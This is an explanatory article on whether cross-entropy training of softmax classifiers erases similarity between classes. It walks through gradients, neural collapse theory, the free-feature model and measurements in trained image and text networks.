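# Do softmax classifiers trained with cross-entropy erase the relations between classes?

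## The argument and what it claims

A softmax classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as cat, dog and truck, by giving each class a probability. Many image-recognition systems work this way, and language models use the same last step to predict the next word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. These networks usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the right answer little probability. A common argument holds that minimising this loss also drives each class toward a direction at right angles to all the others, until the network's last internal layer no longer shows that a cat is more like a dog than like a truck. These differences in similarity between pairs of classes are called the inter-class structure.

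The claim matters to anyone who reuses that layer to compare images or cares which mistakes a classifier makes. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car, for which mistaking a person for a tree is much more serious than mistaking a lamppost for a tree.

### The classifier, the loss and its gradients

All the layers of the network except the last turn an input into a vector of numbers, h. These are the penultimate-layer features. The last layer holds a class weight vector w_k and a bias b_k for each class k, and from them it computes one score per class, the logit:

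z_k = w_k · h + b_k

The softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression*, in Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

Training compares these probabilities with a target y. A one-hot target puts probability 1 on one class and 0 on all others, while a soft target spreads the probability over several classes. The cross-entropy loss is

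L = −Σ_k y_k log p_k

and for a one-hot target everything drops out of the sum except minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. If the picture in the example shows a chicken, the loss is about 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is about 2.30.

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training takes small steps the opposite way. For the logits the gradient is simply prediction minus target, p_k − y_k. The chain rule then gives the gradients for the features and for the class weight vectors:

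∂L/∂h = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) w_k

∂L/∂w_k = (p_k − y_k) h

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, split each of these into a "pull" and a "push". Suppose the network gives a photograph of a cat probability 0.80 for cat, 0.19 for dog and 0.01 for truck. One training step pulls h toward w_cat with strength 0.20 and pushes it away from w_dog with strength 0.19 and from w_truck with strength 0.01. It also pushes w_dog and w_truck away from h in the same proportions. The push is nineteen times stronger for dog than for truck only because the network still gives dog nineteen times the probability. Training therefore pushes hardest between the classes that the network still confuses, which are usually the similar ones.

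The push also weakens as the correct class gains probability. Once the photograph gets 0.98 for cat, 0.019 for dog and 0.001 for truck, each push is a tenth as strong as before. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which each wrong class gets a push in proportion to its probability and the gradient is small once the correct class dominates. A network trained for a finite time may therefore keep some of its original unevenness.

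These formulas can mislead as a description of training, because the optimiser never changes h directly. It changes the weights of the earlier layers, which all images share, so a step that moves the features of one cat photograph away from w_dog also shifts the features of the dog photographs. Beggas (2026) derives the same gradient in *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* but, for this reason, does not treat it as a description of how features move in a real network.

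### The argument in steps

The complaint is old by the standards of the field. As early as 2013, Frome, Corrado and colleagues, in *DeViSE*, wrote that ordinary classifiers "treat all labels as disconnected and unrelated". *Improving Model Training via Self-learned Label Representations* (2022) has a stronger version, in which one-hot encoding "destroys any semantic relationships" between categories. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

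1. One-hot targets are orthogonal and equally far apart. The dot product of any two is zero and the distance between them is √2, for cat and dog as much as for cat and truck. This is a fact about the labels.
2. The loss counts every wrong class alike. On a cat photograph it depends only on the probability of cat, so 0.19 on dog and 0.01 on truck costs exactly as much as the reverse. In the example of Perotti, Bertolotto and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding*, a picture of a spoon makes tea-spoon and shark equally wrong. This is a fact about the loss on a single example.
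3. Permuting the class representations leaves the loss unchanged. Give the dogs the features, class weight vector and bias that the trucks had, give the trucks those of the dogs, and the total comes out the same. This is a fact about the loss, provided that the classes have equally many examples and that features can go anywhere.
4. Nothing in the loss therefore rewards keeping cat near dog, while the push is strongest between classes that are close. The best arrangement spaces all classes equally. This is a fact about the loss only under added conditions, such as a limit on the lengths of the vectors.
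5. Trained networks arrive at that arrangement, and the inter-class structure is gone from the penultimate layer. This is a prediction about networks, and only measurements can settle it.

The permutation argument comes from *Learning Structured Representations by Embedding Class Hierarchy* (Zeng, Tachet des Combes and Zhao, 2023), which observes that a corgi ought to be closer to a chihuahua than to a panda, but that classification performance does not depend on this. The argument shows that an arrangement with cat beside dog has the same loss as a permuted arrangement with cat beside truck. It does not show that either has a higher loss than equal spacing, though people tend to read more into it than it proves. A loss with this symmetry could still be lowest at unequally spaced arrangements, each tied with its permuted copies.

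Nor does a loss close to zero require equal spacing. Beggas gives a counterexample with three classes, whose logit vectors are

(2, 0, −2), (−2, 2, 0) and (−2, 0, 2)

all multiplied by a growing number t. The correct class has the highest score in each, and the loss on all three tends to zero as t grows. Call the classes truck, cat and dog. The cosine between the vectors for cat and dog is +1/2, between truck and cat −1/2, and between truck and dog −1. Cat and dog stay close the whole way down. Equal spacing does better at any given length: with t = 1 the loss is about 0.14 per example, and equally spaced vectors of the same length would bring it to about 0.06. But both figures can get as close to zero as one likes by making the vectors longer, so the force of the argument depends on what keeps the lengths in check.

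The condition that features can go anywhere is a larger gap. Swapping the dogs and the trucks does not change the loss, but some function from pixels to features would have to place cats far from dogs, with which they share fur, ears and four legs, and close to trucks. Images that look alike tend to start out with similar features. Training on dog photographs pulls w_dog toward the features of dogs, and if those lie near the features of cats, w_dog ends up near the cat features too, whatever the labels look like. The argument does not cover how much of this similarity survives training.

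Even the loss reflects similarity between classes more than a single example suggests. Dive into Deep Learning considers a blurry photograph that is 60 percent likely to show a shirt and 40 percent likely to show a T-shirt. The expected loss is lowest when the network assigns these classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Each label is one-hot, but the labels of many such photographs average to a soft target that shows which classes are easy to confuse. The argument is strongest for data in which every image has one clear label.

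Some researchers whose terms the argument uses do not accept its last step. In *Orthogonal Projection Loss*, Ranasinghe, Naseer and colleagues (2021) observe that one-hot targets are orthogonal. But they say that cross-entropy imposes only a "relative constraint", since the correct class merely has to outscore the others, and that it does not explicitly force the features of different classes apart. They added a loss term that forces these features toward right angles, which would be pointless if cross-entropy reliably did so alone. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) treats equal spacing as the theoretical optimum for balanced classes, but it also says that standard training does not enforce this in practice.

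### Three things "discarded" can mean

There are at least three ways to check whether a trained network has erased the relations between classes, and they can give different results for the same network.

- Equal spacing of class means. A class mean is the average of the penultimate-layer features of all examples of one class. On this reading, the mean for cat is no closer to the mean for dog than to the mean for truck.
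- Vanishing variation inside classes. All photographs of cats end up with the same features, so a cat that looks rather like a dog is indistinguishable from any other cat.
- No recoverable relations. Nothing that reads the features, however cleverly, can find out which classes resemble each other.

Whether classes are equally spaced in angle depends on the origin from which the angles are measured, and the loss does not determine that origin. Adding the same vector v to the features of every input and subtracting w_k · v from each bias leaves all the logits unchanged, so the raw angles between class means can be almost anything. The usual solution is to centre the class means by subtracting their average from each one before measuring the angles. Centring turns K orthogonal vectors of equal length into a regular simplex, in which the cosine between every pair is −1/(K−1). The angle between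 each pair is then 120 degrees for three classes and about 90.06 degrees for a thousand, so describing the classes as orthogonal is only slightly inaccurate when there are many of them.

Class means can be equally spaced even if variation within classes remains, so individual cats may scatter around their mean, with the dog-like ones leaning toward dog. Variation can also vanish without equal spacing, if each class shrinks to a point but the cat point stays nearer to the dog point than to some others. Equal spacing and vanishing variation are both part of neural collapse, a late-training pattern in which features gather at their class means and the centred means approach a regular simplex. If both held exactly, h would contain only the label, and no relations could be recovered from it. In practice neither holds exactly, which matters a great deal for the third reading. Variation that is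 tiny compared with the distance between classes may be enough to recover the relations if the readout can magnify it. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu found in 2023 that the small variation left after apparent collapse still accurately reflects the structure of the inputs. Evidence that the angles are equal therefore does not show that the relations are unrecoverable, and most of the disagreement in the literature comes from treating these two claims as one.

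The standard tool for testing the third reading is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The researcher freezes the network, collects its features and trains a separate linear classifier to predict some property from them. The probe measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information in the features, not how much information there is. Later layers cannot contain more information about the input than earlier ones, yet when Alain and Bengio attached probes to ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, the error at predicting the class fell from 99 percent on the raw pixels to 31 percent at the last block of layers. A failed probe therefore shows that the relations are not available in linear form, but they may still be present in the features.

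A probe's success also needs careful interpretation. Alain and Bengio found that even the random, untrained first layers of a small digit classifier cut a probe's error from 8 to 2 percent. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews this and related problems, including that a probe can memorise its training data. One remedy in his review is to add a control task with random labels and measure how much better the probe does on the real property than on the control.

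That control is essential here because a linear probe can split the corners of a regular simplex into any two groups. Even if a network had collapsed completely, a probe for "animal or vehicle" would score perfectly, and so would a probe for the meaningless grouping of cat and truck against dog and ship. A fair test has to probe for something that the class label does not already determine, such as a distinction between examples within one class.

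Every classifier comes with one readout, its final layer, and Frome and colleagues had already tested it in the paper that called labels disconnected. They took a standard softmax classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and checked how many of its top 20 guesses for an image were on a list of related classes drawn from ImageNet's class hierarchy. The share was 0.319, or about six guesses in twenty, of which at most one can be the true label. Chance would give 0.042. They also trained a model to match each image to a random vector for its label, so that the targets contained no deliberate similarity between classes, and it still scored 0.248 or 0.292, depending on the length of the vectors. The relatedness in those guesses can hardly have come from the labels, so it must have come from the images. However, these were validation images that the network had not trained on, so the test doesn't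 show how far the features of the training images had collapsed.

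## What the loss prefers when features can move freely

The fourth step of the argument, that equal spacing is the best arrangement, has been proved in a simplified model. The model includes the features, the class weight vectors and the labels, but not the images. How far the result applies to real networks depends on the model's assumptions, some of which matter much more than others.

### The free-feature model

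A real network computes each image's features using weights that all images share. The free-feature model instead gives each training example its own feature vector h, which the optimiser sets directly. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) describes this as peeling off the top layer of a network and replacing everything beneath it with these free vectors. The optimiser chooses the feature vectors and the class weight vectors together to minimise the average cross-entropy loss, with one limit on the average squared length of the features and another on that of the weight vectors.

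The usual justification for this model is that modern networks are flexible enough to map their training examples to almost any features. E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Emergence of Tetrahedral Symmetry in the Final and Penultimate Layers*, point out that large networks can fit even random labels. They think this supports using the model to find where the minimum lies, but not necessarily to describe how training gets there. Fang and colleagues admit that their derivation of the model "lacks rigor".

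The limits on length are essential, because without them there is no minimum, only arrangements that keep improving as they get longer.

### Why equal spacing wins

Suppose that there are K classes with equally many examples, that no feature vector is longer than R_h and no class weight vector longer than R_w, and that the features have at least K − 1 dimensions. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(z_k) gives the loss on an example of class k in a convenient form:

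L = log(1 + Σ_{j≠k} exp(z_j − z_k))

The margin m of the example is its correct logit minus the average of its K − 1 wrong logits. The exponential function is convex (its graph curves upward), so by Jensen's inequality, the average of the exponentials of several numbers is never less than the exponential of their average. For a given margin, the sum is therefore at least (K − 1) exp(−m), and it reaches this minimum when all the wrong logits are equal.

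The function log(1 + (K − 1) exp(−m)) is itself convex in m, so the same inequality applies again, this time across examples. If m̄ is the average margin over the whole training set, then

mean loss ≥ log(1 + (K − 1) exp(−m̄))

It remains to find out how large m̄ can get. Writing w̄ for the average of the class weight vectors, a little algebra turns the margin of an example of class k into

m = K/(K − 1) × (w_k − w̄) · h

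A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, and subtracting w̄ can only reduce the average squared length of the weight vectors. Hence

m̄ ≤ K/(K − 1) × R_w R_h

Biases do not help, because raising the bias of one class increases the margins of its examples and lowers those of the other classes' examples by the same total.

An arrangement reaches the lowest possible loss only if none of these steps gives anything away. On each example all the wrong logits have to be equal, and the margins have to be equal across examples. The weight vectors must have full length and average to zero, and every feature vector must have full length and point along the weight vector of its own class. This last condition gives all examples of a class the same features, so the variation inside classes vanishes. The equal wrong logits mean that w_k has the same dot product c with every other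 weight vector. Because the weight vectors sum to zero,

0 = w_k · Σ_j w_j = R_w² + (K − 1)c

which gives c = −R_w²/(K − 1) and a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between every pair. This is the regular simplex.

Lu and Steinerberger gave essentially this proof, for one feature vector of length 1 per class, in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2020). They wanted to explain neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho had reported in trained networks earlier that year. E and Wojtowytsch reached a similar result in the same month as Lu and Steinerberger, using a different proof. They first showed that replacing each example's logits with the average for its class never raises the loss, then found the best position for each class separately.

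The proof does not depend much on the exact form of the limits, and it also works with the average limits of Fang and colleagues. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) replaces hard limits with penalties on the squared lengths and again finds equal lengths and a cosine of −1/(K − 1). With these penalties, every point where the gradient is zero is either a global minimum or a saddle from which some direction leads down, so there are no poor local minima where an optimiser could get stuck.

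### Cat, dog and truck

Suppose three classes each have a feature vector of length 1 in the plane. The class weight vectors equal the feature vectors, there are no biases, and each logit is 4 times the dot product of a feature vector and a class weight vector.

With the three vectors 120 degrees apart, a cat example has a logit of 4 for cat and −2 for each of the other two classes. The margin is 6, the maximum, and the loss is log(1 + 2 exp(−6)), or about 0.005. Examples of the other two classes have the same loss.

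If cat and dog are instead 60 degrees apart, with truck 150 degrees from both, the logit for dog on a cat example rises to 2 and the logit for truck falls to about −3.5. The loss on cats and dogs rises to about 0.127. The loss on trucks falls to about 0.001 because they are now further from the other two classes, but it could have fallen by at most 0.005. The mean loss is about 0.085, seventeen times the value for equal spacing.

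The average margin has fallen only slightly, from 6 to about 5.6. If every example had that margin over every wrong class, the mean loss would be only 0.007. Nearly all the extra loss comes from the one pair of classes that are close together. Because of the exponential in the loss, reducing one margin raises the loss far more than increasing another by the same amount lowers it.

However, the final layer can make up for much of this. If the cat and dog features stay 60 degrees apart but the weight vectors can turn, the mean loss falls to about 0.019, with w_cat and w_dog about 145 degrees apart at the optimum. That is still roughly four times the loss for equal spacing, so the simplex remains the better arrangement. But the loss pushes similar features apart less strongly than 0.085 suggests, because a good final layer can separate classes whose features are fairly close.

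### Where the word "orthogonal" comes from

The theorem gives angles slightly above 90 degrees, and they quickly approach 90 degrees as classes are added. The cosine is −0.11 for 10 classes and −0.001 for 1,000.

*Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) looks at the softmax outputs instead of the features. Training drives these outputs toward the one-hot targets, which are exactly orthogonal.

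The features themselves are often orthogonal too, or would be at the optimum. Many networks end their penultimate layer with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Two vectors without negative entries cannot have a negative dot product, so the angle between them is at most a right angle. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024) proved in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model* that the optimal class means under this restriction are exactly orthogonal if there are at least as many dimensions as classes.

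Centring K orthogonal vectors of equal length r turns them into a regular simplex. Their average has squared length r²/K, and its dot product with each vector is also r²/K. After subtracting the average, the dot product of any two vectors is −r²/K and the squared length of each is r²(K − 1)/K, so the cosine between any two is again −1/(K − 1). The class weight vectors can have negative entries, and in the solution of Dang and colleagues they form a regular simplex even though the raw features do not.

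The restriction raises the loss when there are few classes. In the cat, dog and truck example, orthogonal features with the best weight vectors have a loss of about 0.015 instead of 0.005. With hundreds of classes, the difference nearly disappears.

### Unequal class sizes

The proof requires every class to have the same number of examples. Fang and colleagues studied the free-feature model when some classes are much larger than others and found an effect they called minority collapse. As the ratio of large to small class sizes grows, the weight vectors of the small classes move closer together, and beyond a finite ratio they are identical. The network then gives all the small classes the same probability for any given image.

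This happens because the average vector length is limited, and separating a class with few examples lowers the average loss only a little. Past the threshold, at the optimum, all of the allowed length goes to the large classes.

Fang and colleagues then tested the prediction by training VGG13, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They kept 5,000 images in each of seven classes and reduced the number in the other three. The average cosine between the three small classes' weight vectors rose to 1 at close to the predicted ratio. This is probably the best evidence for the model, since the model predicted something nobody had yet seen in a network.

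For non-negative features, Dang and colleagues worked out the threshold exactly. With N examples in total and penalties of strength λ_W on the weights and λ_H on the features, class k collapses when its number of examples n_k satisfies

n_k ≤ N² × K/(K − 1) × λ_W λ_H

With 30,000 images in ten classes and both penalties set to 0.0001, a class collapses if it has ten images or fewer. Above that threshold, the features of different classes stay orthogonal, but the weight vectors of small classes still form smaller angles with each other than those of large classes do. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (Hong and Ling, 2023) drops the restriction to non-negative features. In this version, the examples of each class still gather at one point, but the angles between class means are no longer equal.

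In the solution of Dang and colleagues, the angle between two classes' weight vectors depends only on how many examples the classes have, not on how similar they are. Among classes of the same size, every pair is separated by the same angle. If cats and trucks are rare in the training data and dogs are common, the vector for cat ends up close to the one for truck rather than the one for dog. Uneven angles in a network trained on classes of unequal size are therefore weak evidence that it has learned which classes resemble each other.

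The effect of class sizes also depends on the kind of limit. E and Wojtowytsch cap the length of each feature vector and how much the final layer as a whole can stretch a vector. Under these limits, each class can reach its best position without limiting the others, so class sizes don't affect the result. Fang and colleagues use an average limit, which is closer to weight decay, the usual penalty on the squared size of a network's weights. E and Wojtowytsch also expected class sizes to matter in practice.

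### When nothing limits the lengths

A network trained without any penalty can lower its loss by spacing its classes more evenly or by making its vectors longer. In the cat, dog and truck example, the loss is 0.085 when cat and dog are 60 degrees apart and the multiplier is 4. Raising the multiplier to about 9.8 lowers the loss to 0.005, the same as equal spacing gave with a multiplier of 4, without changing any of the angles.

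Growing longer also reduces the benefit of rearranging. At a multiplier of 10, the loss is about 0.0045 higher for the uneven arrangement than for equal spacing, and at 20 it is only about 0.00003 higher. The loss therefore barely pushes a very confident network toward equal angles. The growth also slows. E and Wojtowytsch expect a network's outputs to increase only with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of the time adds about the same amount.

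Even endless training might not lead to the simplex. Dang and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Ji and colleagues that, in the free-feature model without penalties, the lengths grow without limit as training continues. The directions settle at a point that meets the necessary conditions for the largest possible margin but may not achieve it.

*Neural Collapse by Design*, the 2026 paper that calls equal spacing the theoretical optimum, says ordinary training fails to reach it because of this freedom of scale. Penalising only the class weight vectors does not fix the problem, because halving them and doubling the features reduces the penalty without changing any logit. The optimiser can therefore keep shrinking the weights and growing the features. Penalising the weights, features and biases together would give a proper minimum, but it leaves several penalty strengths to tune.

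In practice, weight decay usually covers the earlier layers as well, which discourages long features. But Fang and colleagues show that the simplex result fails if the limit on the features uses any measure of length other than the Euclidean one. They simply assume that weight decay in the earlier layers amounts to a Euclidean limit, which E and Wojtowytsch doubt.

*Neural Collapse by Design* also uses the effective rank to gauge how far ordinary training falls short of a regular simplex. This measures how many directions the centred class means use about equally. A regular simplex would score 9 for ten classes and 99 for a hundred. After training with cross-entropy, ResNet18, another image classifier, scored 8.6 on CIFAR-10 but only 57.1 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. Two losses that fix all lengths at 1 reached 99.0 on CIFAR-100. The paper introduces these losses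 as rivals to cross-entropy, so its baseline deserves some caution. Still, a network can evidently classify almost as well without equal spacing, since cross-entropy got 72.1 percent of the CIFAR-100 test images right, against 73.6 percent for the better of the two losses.

Penalties can even favour an arrangement other than the regular simplex. The free-feature model has one layer after the free vectors, but researchers have also studied versions with several. *CÆNL* (2026) cites an analysis of these deeper models in which solutions of lower rank achieve a lower penalised loss than full neural collapse. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), which studies networks that learn modular arithmetic, describes recent theory the same way. The likely reason is that weight decay on a stack of layers acts roughly like a penalty on each direction the stack uses. A regular simplex uses K − 1 directions, the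 most that K centred vectors can occupy, so with enough layers and enough decay, crowding the classes into fewer directions lowers the total of loss and penalty.

### More classes than directions

A regular simplex of K vectors needs K − 1 dimensions. The image classifier ResNet-50 has 2,048 features for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which is more than enough. Language models have far more words in their vocabularies than dimensions in their features, so equal spacing is impossible for them.

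Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, worked out what replaces the regular simplex when there is no room for one and all vectors have length 1. Their result holds in the limit of a very small temperature. The temperature is the number that divides the logits before the softmax, so a multiplier of 4 is a temperature of 1/4. The best weight vectors then form a "softmax code", which maximizes the smallest distance between any one vector and the region spanned by all the others. When there is room for a regular simplex, the softmax code is that simplex. In two dimensions it is a regular polygon.

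In *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) found all the softmax codes for d + 2 to 2d classes in d dimensions. In these codes, the closest pairs of classes are exactly orthogonal. The other pairs are further apart, and there can be more than one way to arrange them. For example, six classes in four dimensions can form two triangles in orthogonal planes, with six pairs at 120 degrees and nine at 90. They can also form a tetrahedron and a pair of opposite vectors, with six pairs at about 109 degrees, one at 180 and eight at 90. The tetrahedron and opposite pair have the lower loss at low temperatures, while the two triangles have the lower loss at high temperatures.

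With very many classes, the vectors spread evenly over the sphere. Lu and Steinerberger proved this for the limit where the number of classes goes to infinity and the dimension stays fixed. Each class is then close to some classes and far from others.

Unequal distances leave room for inter-class structure, because some classes are closer together than others. Something other than the loss must determine which classes become neighbours, because the permutation argument also holds for a softmax code. Swapping dog and truck in a simplex leaves all the angles between classes the same, but in a softmax code it determines whether cat is next to dog or truck.

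### The missing input

*Neural Collapse*, a review by Kothapalli (2022), describes the features in this model as disconnected from all the earlier layers and from the input. The model's solution would be the same if every photograph of a cat were replaced with random noise. Because the model contains no resemblance between cats and dogs, it cannot show whether that resemblance survives training.

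The model did correctly predict minority collapse, and *Neural Collapse by Design* cites work by Súkeník and colleagues from 2024 and 2025 that formally justifies the model for some deep networks. But both *Neural Collapse by Design* and *CÆNL* acknowledge that the theory does not directly describe how a whole network trains.

E and Wojtowytsch constructed small cases in which the positions of the inputs can keep a network from giving every point in a class the same output. In one case, the points at −1 and 1 belong to one class and the point at 0 belongs to the other. A network with three hidden units could give both outer points the same output, but gradient descent from their chosen starting weights achieves this only if one outer point is exactly twice as common as the other. The failure is mild, though. If the outer points are equally common, their outputs end up differing by log 2,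 or about 0.69, but both outputs keep growing, so the gap slowly vanishes relative to their size.

Their other example is a bigger problem for the theory. One class lies between −2 and −1, the other lies between 1 and 2, and the classifier is a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. Gradient descent leads to a maximum-margin classifier, and in the ones that E and Wojtowytsch write down, the output at 2 is between 1.5 and 2 times as large as the output at 1, so the variation within the class does not fade even in relative terms. Such networks are much simpler than an image classifier, but they note that the last two layers of a deep network form a shallow network. If the classes are not already well arranged when they reach those layers, the layers may not collapse them.

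Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with only two feature dimensions on photographs from four CIFAR-10 classes: automobile, cat, dog and truck. The best arrangement is a square, and there are three ways to assign the classes to its corners, depending on which class sits opposite cat. All three have exactly the same loss in the free-feature model. In all five training runs, the network put cat and dog at neighbouring corners.

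That is suggestive, but two of the three assignments make cat and dog neighbours, so five out of five would happen by chance about 13 percent of the time. In a more telling test, Jiang and colleagues fixed the weight vectors in each of the three assignments and trained only the rest of the network. The network classified 89.95 percent of the test images correctly with cat opposite dog, and 91.90 and 92.13 percent in the two assignments with cat next to dog.

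## Angles measured in trained networks, and what an angle can show

Real networks move toward the arrangement that the free-feature model predicts, but how close they get depends on how long they train and which images the researcher measures. It is also unclear what an angle between two classes means, because many sets of angles are compatible with identical outputs.

### Training past zero error

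In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet image classifiers on seven standard datasets. These were MNIST (handwritten digits, the easiest), FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet (the hardest).

They kept training each network long after it had learned to classify its training images correctly. In this terminal phase, the training error stays near zero while the loss keeps falling, because the network can always become more confident. They counted the phase from 99.9 percent training accuracy, or 99.6 percent on ImageNet, because wrong labels in several of the datasets can stop a network from reaching 100 percent.

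At intervals they measured how closely each network matched four properties:

- Variation inside classes is negligible compared with the distances between class means.
- The centred class means are equally long, and the cosine between every pair is −1/(K − 1).
- The class weight vectors are proportional to the centred class means.
- The network always chooses the class whose mean is closest to the features of the image.

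In Papyan, Han and Donoho's plots, the networks approach all four properties as training goes on, and the variation inside classes keeps shrinking well after the training error reaches zero. The results are curves, without a table of final values, so they are better evidence for the direction of the change than for how complete it was. The four properties are not independent. Papyan, Han and Donoho proved that if the features sit exactly at the corners of a regular simplex, a final layer trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy ends up proportional to the class means and picks the class with the nearest mean.

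They did tabulate test accuracies. These are the figures for the easiest and the hardest dataset, in percent:

| Dataset | Network | When training error reached zero | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VGG | 99.40 | 99.56 |
| MNIST | ResNet | 99.32 | 99.71 |
| MNIST | DenseNet | 99.65 | 99.70 |
| ImageNet | VGG | 47.26 | 50.12 |
| ImageNet | ResNet | 65.41 | 64.45 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet | 65.04 | 62.38 |

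Accuracy rose during the terminal phase in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, but two of the three exceptions were on ImageNet. The ImageNet accuracies are also low compared with the ordinary cross-entropy baselines that Ranasinghe and colleagues give, which are 76.15 percent for ResNet-50 and 69.91 percent for the much smaller ResNet18. Ordinary ImageNet training usually stops while the network still gets many training images wrong. The ImageNet networks that Papyan, Han and Donoho measured are therefore probably not much like the ones people reuse to compare images.

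### What the averages can hide

Papyan, Han and Donoho checked for equal angles by computing the cosine for every pair of classes, then plotting the standard deviation of the cosines and their average distance from −1/(K − 1). With many classes, both can be tiny even if a lot of structure between classes remains.

Suppose that each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes kept one close relative, at a cosine of 0.5, and that all the other pairs were equally spaced. Only 500 of the 499,500 pairs would be close. The standard deviation of the cosines would be about 0.016, and their average distance from −1/999 would be about 0.001. Cosines between random directions in 2,048 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.022. Even if every class kept nine close relatives, the standard deviation would only be about 0.05.

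The measure is more sensitive with few classes. If cat and dog had a cosine of 0.5 in CIFAR-10 and the other eight classes were spread as evenly as possible, the standard deviation would be about 0.10. The summaries are therefore least informative for ImageNet, where related classes are most interesting because the dataset includes over a hundred breeds of dog. A list of the closest pairs would show more than an average over all pairs.

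The measure of variation inside classes has a different blind spot. It is

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / K

where Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their class means and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is not zero and returns zero in the rest. Any variation in a direction in which the class means do not differ is therefore multiplied by zero. ResNet18 normally has 512 features, and ten class means differ in at most nine directions, so on CIFAR-10 the measure ignores the other 503.

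The measure counts only variation along the differences between classes. This makes sense for predicting classification errors, because only that variation can cause confusion. But a value near zero does not prove that all photographs of cats have the same features, because they could still differ in the directions that the measure leaves out.

### Ordinary training and unseen images

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for collapse in networks trained for the usual number of epochs (passes through the training data). They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet on two image datasets, and the language model BERT on two text datasets. In all four cases, they found that collapse either does not occur or would take longer than standard training.

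They had initially hypothesised that collapse explains why retraining only the last layer on fresh data helps a network with rare groups of examples. The result is more believable because they had hoped to find the opposite, but its scope is narrow. They measured only the variation inside classes, with the same trace formula. Three of their datasets have two classes, so for those the formula measures variation along only one direction, the line through the two class means. These datasets also could not have tested equal spacing, because two centred class means point in exactly opposite directions whatever the network does.

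This does not contradict Papyan, Han and Donoho, whose claim was about the terminal phase. But it shows that a finding about networks trained long after reaching zero error may not hold for a network fine-tuned for a few epochs. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (2024) makes a broader claim. According to its discussion section, neither the feature layers of deep networks nor recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a part of the brain involved in recognising objects, support the collapse hypothesis.

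Researchers also disagree about whether collapse occurs on images the network has not trained on. In AIhub's interview *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), about follow-up work by Papyan, Han and Donoho, the interviewee says that collapse does occur on test data, but much more slowly. Hill and colleagues say that it happens only on the training set, citing a 2022 paper by Hui and colleagues.

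Complete collapse on test data is impossible for any network that makes mistakes. If a network chooses the class with the nearest mean, every test image it gets wrong is closer to the mean of another class than to the mean of its own class. On CIFAR-100, the fully trained networks of Papyan, Han and Donoho still misclassified between 23 and 36 percent of the test images. Features can move closer to their class means on average, but the misclassified images keep the variation within classes above zero.

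Mistakes also make the class means reflect relations between classes again. For example, a ten-class network's training features might collapse to a regular simplex, with a cosine of −0.11 between every pair of classes. Suppose that on test images, 15 percent of cats land exactly on the dog point, 15 percent of dogs land exactly on the cat point, and every other image lands on its own class's point. The average test cat and the average test dog are then both mixtures of the two points, and the cosine between these averages is +0.24. A researcher who measured test images would correctly conclude that the network places cats near dogs, and one who measured training images would correctly conclude that it places all classes equally far apart.

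### Class similarities on CIFAR-100

This affects how to read the class-similarity matrices in *Orthogonal Projection Loss*. Ranasinghe and colleagues trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy alone, and again with their orthogonality loss added. They averaged the features of each class over the test set and computed the cosine between every pair of averages. The averages were clearly further from orthogonal with cross-entropy alone than with the added loss.

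This fits their view that cross-entropy does not enforce orthogonality by itself, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The network trained with cross-entropy alone classified 72.40 percent of test images correctly, so confusions between similar classes would have made the test averages somewhat similar whatever the training features looked like. Their formula also uses cosines of uncentred features, so a component shared by all the features could raise every cosine.

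Some relations survive even when the loss explicitly works against them. The *Supplementary* to *Orthogonal Projection Loss* describes two rows of the matrix for the network trained with the extra loss. Dolphin has low similarity to nearly every class except shark, otter and oak tree. The paper attributes the oak tree's similarity to blue backgrounds, which are sea in one case and sky in the other. Pear is about equally similar to most classes but less similar to tank and shark. The paper describes these relations as easier to interpret than those in the network trained with cross-entropy alone. Two rows out of a hundred are limited evidence, and the oak tree is a reminder that similarity between features can come from the background of a photograph.

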